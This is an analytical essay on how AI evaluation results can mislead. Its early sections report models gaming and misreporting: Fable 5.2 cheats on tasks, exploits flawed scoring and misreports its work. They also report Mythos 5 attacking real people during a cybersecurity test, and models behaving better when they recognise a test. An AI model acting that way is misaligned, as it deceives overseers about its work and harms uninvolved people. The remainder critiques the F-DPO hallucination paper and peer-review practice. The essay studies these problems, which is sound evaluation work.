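| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Readers of the system card know that the audit results may be biased, but they can't correct for it.

Models don't always say when they think they are being tested, so developers can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say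 so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An experiment can measure how a model's beliefs about its situation affect its behavior by changing only those beliefs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. This sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

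The results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The sentence may also have partly served as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Even so, the case shows how a better score can mislead. On a wider benchmark of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%. But after looking more closely and trying an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 misreported its work and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5.

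Awareness of a test can also make behavior worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a belief that nothing was real can't fully explain its behavior.

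According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), later models have behaved better in such tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. A laboratory deciding whether to keep an alignment method faces the same uncertainty, because either could produce the same improvement in the score.

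Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behavior in that case is weaker evidence, since the model may be behaving well because of the test. If models often recognize a release test, its results are therefore better grounds for stopping a launch than for concluding that training has worked.

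## Which checks would catch a spurious gain, and what would they cost?

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such checks work in practice. It introduced F-DPO, a variant of DPO that uses labels for factual accuracy. Its main result is that Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. The rate is the share of answers that the LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The preprint appeared in January 2026, and the peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Findings of ACL 2026* in July.

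### Label flipping and the margin

When the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", people who label preference pairs may prefer a fluent sentence naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra". DPO then trains the model to write more like the wrong answer.

Chaduvula and colleagues started with about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a public dataset, and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. After balancing the mixture, they had 45,000 pairs.

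Label flipping swaps the two answers whenever the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. This leaves 20,000 pairs with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one, 15,000 in which both are factual, and 10,000 in which both are hallucinated.

The margin applies only to the 20,000 pairs that differ in factuality. For these, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(m-\lambda)\bigr)$$

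where $m$ is the gap between the two changes in log-probability (5 in the earlier DPO example) and $\lambda$ is the margin, set to 100 for the main results. The other 25,000 pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. With beta at 0.1, a pair with a gap of 5 has a DPO loss of 0.474 but an F-DPO loss of 9.5. The gap would have to reach 100 before the loss fell to 0.693, where DPO starts.

### Results and ablations

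Chaduvula and colleagues tested flipping and the margin separately on five models. The table gives the hallucination rate for each version:

| Model | Starting model | DPO | DPO with flipping | Margin only | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
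| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

On four of the five models, the combination did much better than either part alone. On Gemma 2 9B, DPO with flipping roughly matched F-DPO. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests that the test had 500 prompts. If so, the two methods differed on Gemma by two answers, 32 against 34.

The headline result is far too large to be noise from the choice of prompts. On 500 prompts, the number of low-scoring answers fell from 212 to 42, a drop of 34 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Training noise also looks small. Across three seeds on Llama 3.2 1B, DPO averaged 41.3% and F-DPO averaged 29.2%, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.4 points.

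The same judge also rated F-DPO's answers more helpful than the starting model's on the main test for all seven models in the study, which is evidence against F-DPO having simply taught them to say very little. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a factual-or-hallucinated label can't represent a partly correct answer, that a very large margin may suppress useful qualities such as style, and that using an automated judge for both the training data and the evaluation may introduce shared errors.

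With only the margin, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B have the same hallucination rate (15.0%), average factuality score (7.14) and win rate over DPO (66%). The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. The improvement is less uniform than the abstract suggests, because Gemma 2 2B's hallucination rate was higher after F-DPO (11.6%) than before any tuning (9.8%).

The largest gain did not carry over to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Qwen3-8B's rate there was 1.7% before tuning, 2.0% after DPO and 3.0% after F-DPO. The rise from about 14 answers to 24 could be noise, and the initial rate left little room to improve. F-DPO had a lower rate than DPO on the other six models, including a fall from 15.0% to 9.0% on Llama 3.2 1B.

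### How the margin changes training

Differentiating the loss shows how strongly each pair affects the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(\lambda-m)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta m$, is the direction that widens the gap fastest, by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It is the same for DPO and F-DPO. The margin changes only the weight, $\sigma(\beta(\lambda-m))$, which determines how hard training pushes in that direction. With beta at 0.1, the weights are:

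| Gap $m$ | Weight in DPO ($\lambda=0$) | Weight in F-DPO ($\lambda=100$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.99995 |
| 5 | 0.378 | 0.99993 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.9997 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.500 |

DPO's gradient weight shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide enough gap, while F-DPO's stays near 1 until the gap approaches 100. The reference model is fixed, so it drops out of $\nabla_\theta m$ and affects the gradient only through the weight. It therefore does almost nothing to restrain training on these pairs while the weight stays near 1.

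The margin also gives more weight to factuality. The 20,000 pairs that differ in factuality are 44% of the data, but they have 62% of the total weight at the start of training. If every gap grew to 20, they would have 87%.

A margin of 50 already gives a weight of 0.993 when the gap is zero, so doubling the margin adds almost nothing to the weight early in training. This could explain why results changed little between margins of 50 and 100.

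The formula also changes how to read the "margin only" column. Without flipping, a pair with a hallucinated chosen answer has a margin of −100, which gives it a weight of about 0.00005 at the start. If the software follows the formula, those pairs have almost no effect on training. Using the margin alone is then close to deleting the mislabeled pairs, and ordinary DPO without them would be a simple baseline.

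### Whether DPO had a fair chance

Chaduvula and colleagues tried nine margins between 0 and 100. Their appendix gives one learning rate, 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, and doesn't list a value for beta or a search over DPO's settings. The weights above are therefore based on the common beta value of 0.1. If beta were 0.01, F-DPO's starting weight would be 0.73.

F-DPO led DPO by 21.8 points on Qwen3-8B, and picking the luckiest of nine margins can't explain a gap that large. A rate of 8.4% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 1.2 points, so if all nine settings were equally good, the best would look better than an average one by less than 2 points.

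An undertrained baseline could explain more of the gain. The models were trained with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights in 4 bits to save memory. *dpo trainer*, a documentation page for the TRL library that the team used, recommends a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ for training LoRA adapters with DPO, more than five times the rate in the paper. A low rate may suit F-DPO better than DPO, because F-DPO's margin at least doubles the weight on the pairs that matter most for factuality.

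The natural baseline is therefore DPO trained harder on the flipped labels. A search could try higher learning rates, a beta of 0.01 (which slows the decline in DPO's weights), and a version that counts each of the 20,000 factuality pairs twice. If one of these brought Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate close to 8%, most of the improvement would be due to the relabeled data and stronger training, not the margin. If the best remained near 28%, the evidence for the margin would be much stronger. In either case, the rate would still have fallen from the starting model's 42.4%.

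### One judge for labels and scores

GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and scored the finished models. For labeling, it was told to be "extremely strict" and count even vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, whereas for scoring it was told not to be a harsh critic. But if it makes the same factual error in both roles, a model trained with F-DPO can learn that error and score higher for it.

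Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those three models judge the results. Their leakage score measures how far each judge favors its own student, the model trained on its answers. For example, suppose two judges each give their own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges, its own judge's figure is a fifth above that average, and the leakage score is 20%.

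| Pair of judges | Leakage, Mistral 7B | Leakage, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These main experiments used SFT on text the judge had written, while F-DPO used the judge's labels, so the experiments show a risk but not what happened to F-DPO. They also show that a second judge may not settle the matter, because the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could mean either that neither is biased toward its own student or that the two have similar preferences. In the second case, rescoring F-DPO with Llama 3.3 might repeat GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

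Chaduvula and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8, which is good evidence that the judge's scores are related to accuracy. But they don't give the sample size. The 95% interval would be about 0.67 to 0.88 with 50 answers and 0.77 to 0.83 with 500. A correlation can also miss a bias toward one method. If the judge added a point to every F-DPO answer, its correlation with human scores among those answers would stay the same. A better test would be to have people compare DPO and F-DPO answers without knowing which is which.

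The published examples show that the factuality score can also reward refusals. In one, a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The DPO model complies and gets 1 out of 10 for factuality, mainly because the judge marks the answer down as illegal and unethical. The F-DPO model declines and gets 9. Declining may well be better, but it isn't the same as making fewer false statements. If 50 of the 500 test prompts were harmful requests, a switch from complying to declining could lower the hallucination rate by up to 10 percentage points.

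Harmful prompts might also help explain why Qwen3-8B started at 42.4% on the main test but 1.7% on AlpacaEval. So might harder questions or a problem with how the starting model was run. Scoring harmful requests separately and retesting the starting model would narrow down the cause.

### The TruthfulQA result

For an outside test, Chaduvula and colleagues used 500 TruthfulQA questions with Qwen2.5-14B. The MC1 score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while DPO lowered it to 47.2%. Treating the two results as independent gives

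$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.500\times0.500}{500}+\frac{0.585\times0.415}{500}}\approx 3.1\text{ points}$$

and a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 14.7 points for the gain of 8.5. If the two models disagreed on 20% of the questions, a paired calculation would narrow this to 4.7 to 12.3 points. The gain is therefore unlikely to be noise from the choice of questions, though its size is uncertain.

A score of 58.5% on 500 questions would mean 292.5 correct answers, which is impossible in a single run. Averaging two runs or using a different number of questions would explain the score.

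The MC1 and MC3 scores are also identical in all seven rows of the results. MC3 normally measures the share of true answers that the model rates above every false one. Suppose a question has two true answers, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and its most likely false answer has a probability of 0.02. If MC1 uses the first true answer, MC1 is 100% and MC3 is 50%. The two scores always agree when each question has only one true answer, so the scoring program may have used the MC1 answer lists throughout. In that case, MC1 could still be correct, but MC2, which rose from 35.7% to 53.1%, would not be comparable with scores in other papers.

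Even a correct MC1 score would not show whether the model writes more truthful answers. Two measures of word overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell slightly. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to more cautious, concise writing, which is plausible because word overlap is a poor measure of truth. People could read the model's answers and count both the true and the false claims.

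None of this shows that F-DPO's gain is spurious. The experiments give good evidence that F-DPO lowers the hallucination rate measured by the judge on the main test. They don't show how much of that drop comes from fewer false statements, or whether a well-tuned DPO baseline would do as well.

### The checks in order of cost

These estimates are for a paper with models and data about the same size as F-DPO's. The cost estimates for the smaller checks are rough.

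| Check | Fault it can catch | Rough cost | Who can run it | Valid results it might reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate shares and error bars from the tables | Copying errors, faulty scoring, gains within noise | An hour | Any reader | Averages over several runs that look like impossible shares |
| Count the tuning runs for each method | Weak baseline | An hour | Any reader, if the paper lists them | Gains over a baseline whose default settings happened to be good |
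| Search the training data for test questions | Contamination | A few hours on an ordinary computer | Anyone with the data | Gains on common questions that appear in both by chance |
| Look for surface cues in the test and the preference pairs | Learning a style instead of facts | A few hours on an ordinary computer | Anyone with the data | Gains on subjects where true answers naturally have a distinct style |
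| Rescore saved answers with other judges, with harmful requests separate | Judge bias, refusals counted as accuracy | Tens of dollars | Anyone with the answers | Real gains that a weaker judge can't recognize |
| Retest the starting model and compare at equal coverage | Understated baseline, saying less | A few GPU-hours, plus labels for coverage | Anyone with the models | Useful caution that users would want |
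| Have people compare 200 pairs of answers blind | Errors that LLM judges share | About 33 hours per rater | A team with qualified raters | Small gains, or gains in facts the raters can't verify |
| Give DPO nine settings on the same data | Weak baseline | About 470 GPU-hours | The original team or a funded group | Methods whose merit is that they need little tuning |
| Train both methods with five seeds | A lucky training run | About 500 GPU-hours | The original team or a funded group | Real gains too small for five runs to detect |
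| Test the method in a full training pipeline | Gains that fail on another model or vanish in later training | Thousands of GPU-hours for a large model | A laboratory | Methods that work but don't suit that laboratory's model |

The equal-coverage check takes little work for image descriptions, where Lee needed only one pass of the original model. It takes more work for factual answers, because someone has to decide which true statements an answer should contain.

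Tuning the baseline would cost about $1,400, an estimate based on measured runs. Mahadik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with nine DPO settings on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Training took 169 hours on H100 processors, and testing, including partly trained models and a second judge, took 86. F-DPO makes three passes over 45,000 pairs, which is 2.25 times as much data, so training with nine settings would take about 380 hours. The estimate adds the 86 hours of testing and uses $3 per hour, the price in the study of 20 DPO losses. Using partial runs to narrow the choice to two settings would cut training to about 170 hours.

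No single threshold suits all the checks. If a paper must pass five checks that each wrongly reject 10% of valid results, and the errors are independent, only 59% of valid papers (0.9⁵) will pass all five. A failed check is therefore often a better reason to ask for another experiment than to reject the paper.

### Before publication or after

One reason to require these checks before publication is that the team that wrote the paper already has the data, the working code and the saved answers. An outsider may need weeks to rebuild them, and every laboratory interested in the method may have to repeat that work. Laboratories also rarely publish their results when they reject a method, so private tests don't correct the public record. Small teams that take a method from a training library may not be able to test it at all.

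Published errors can also last for years. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the other author's results could not be reproduced. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe a privacy paper that won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022. Critics later reported that its method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline and was inferior to a standard method. Comparing the two methods before the award could have exposed the problem.

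The opposing argument is that open preprints let useful ideas spread quickly and leave the expensive testing to people who need the results. Two released models had used DPO before it was presented at a conference. A lab must run its own tests anyway, because good settings often don't transfer to another model or dataset. Even a perfect check on Qwen3-8B would not show whether F-DPO helps a much larger model after reinforcement learning.

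Strict requirements would also favor well-funded groups, and reviewers already reject some good work. Schaeffer and colleagues, who would rather correct flawed papers after publication than overhaul peer review, cite the optimizer Distributed Shampoo as an example. ICLR rejected it in 2021, and it later won AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms. Conferences also could not stop anyone from using a method they rejected, because preprints would remain available.

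Whether testing every paper before publication saves money depends on how many papers people try to use. Suppose 1,000 papers propose new methods, and five laboratories each test the same 20 after publication. At $1,400 per baseline search, those 100 tests would cost $140,000, while testing all 1,000 papers beforehand would cost $1.4 million. Testing everything first would save money only if laboratories would otherwise run more than 1,000 tests in total.

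This is a reason to leave the most demanding checks until someone wants to use the method, but it doesn't justify skipping the easy ones. A reviewer could have noticed the identical MC1 and MC3 columns in F-DPO's results without running any code. Conferences could also require the material that makes later checks easier, including a log of every tuning run, the result for each question and the saved answers. For F-DPO, three versions of seven models answering 500 prompts would produce 10,500 answers. At about 4 kilobytes each, they would take up 42 megabytes, well within the 100 megabytes NeurIPS allows for uploads.
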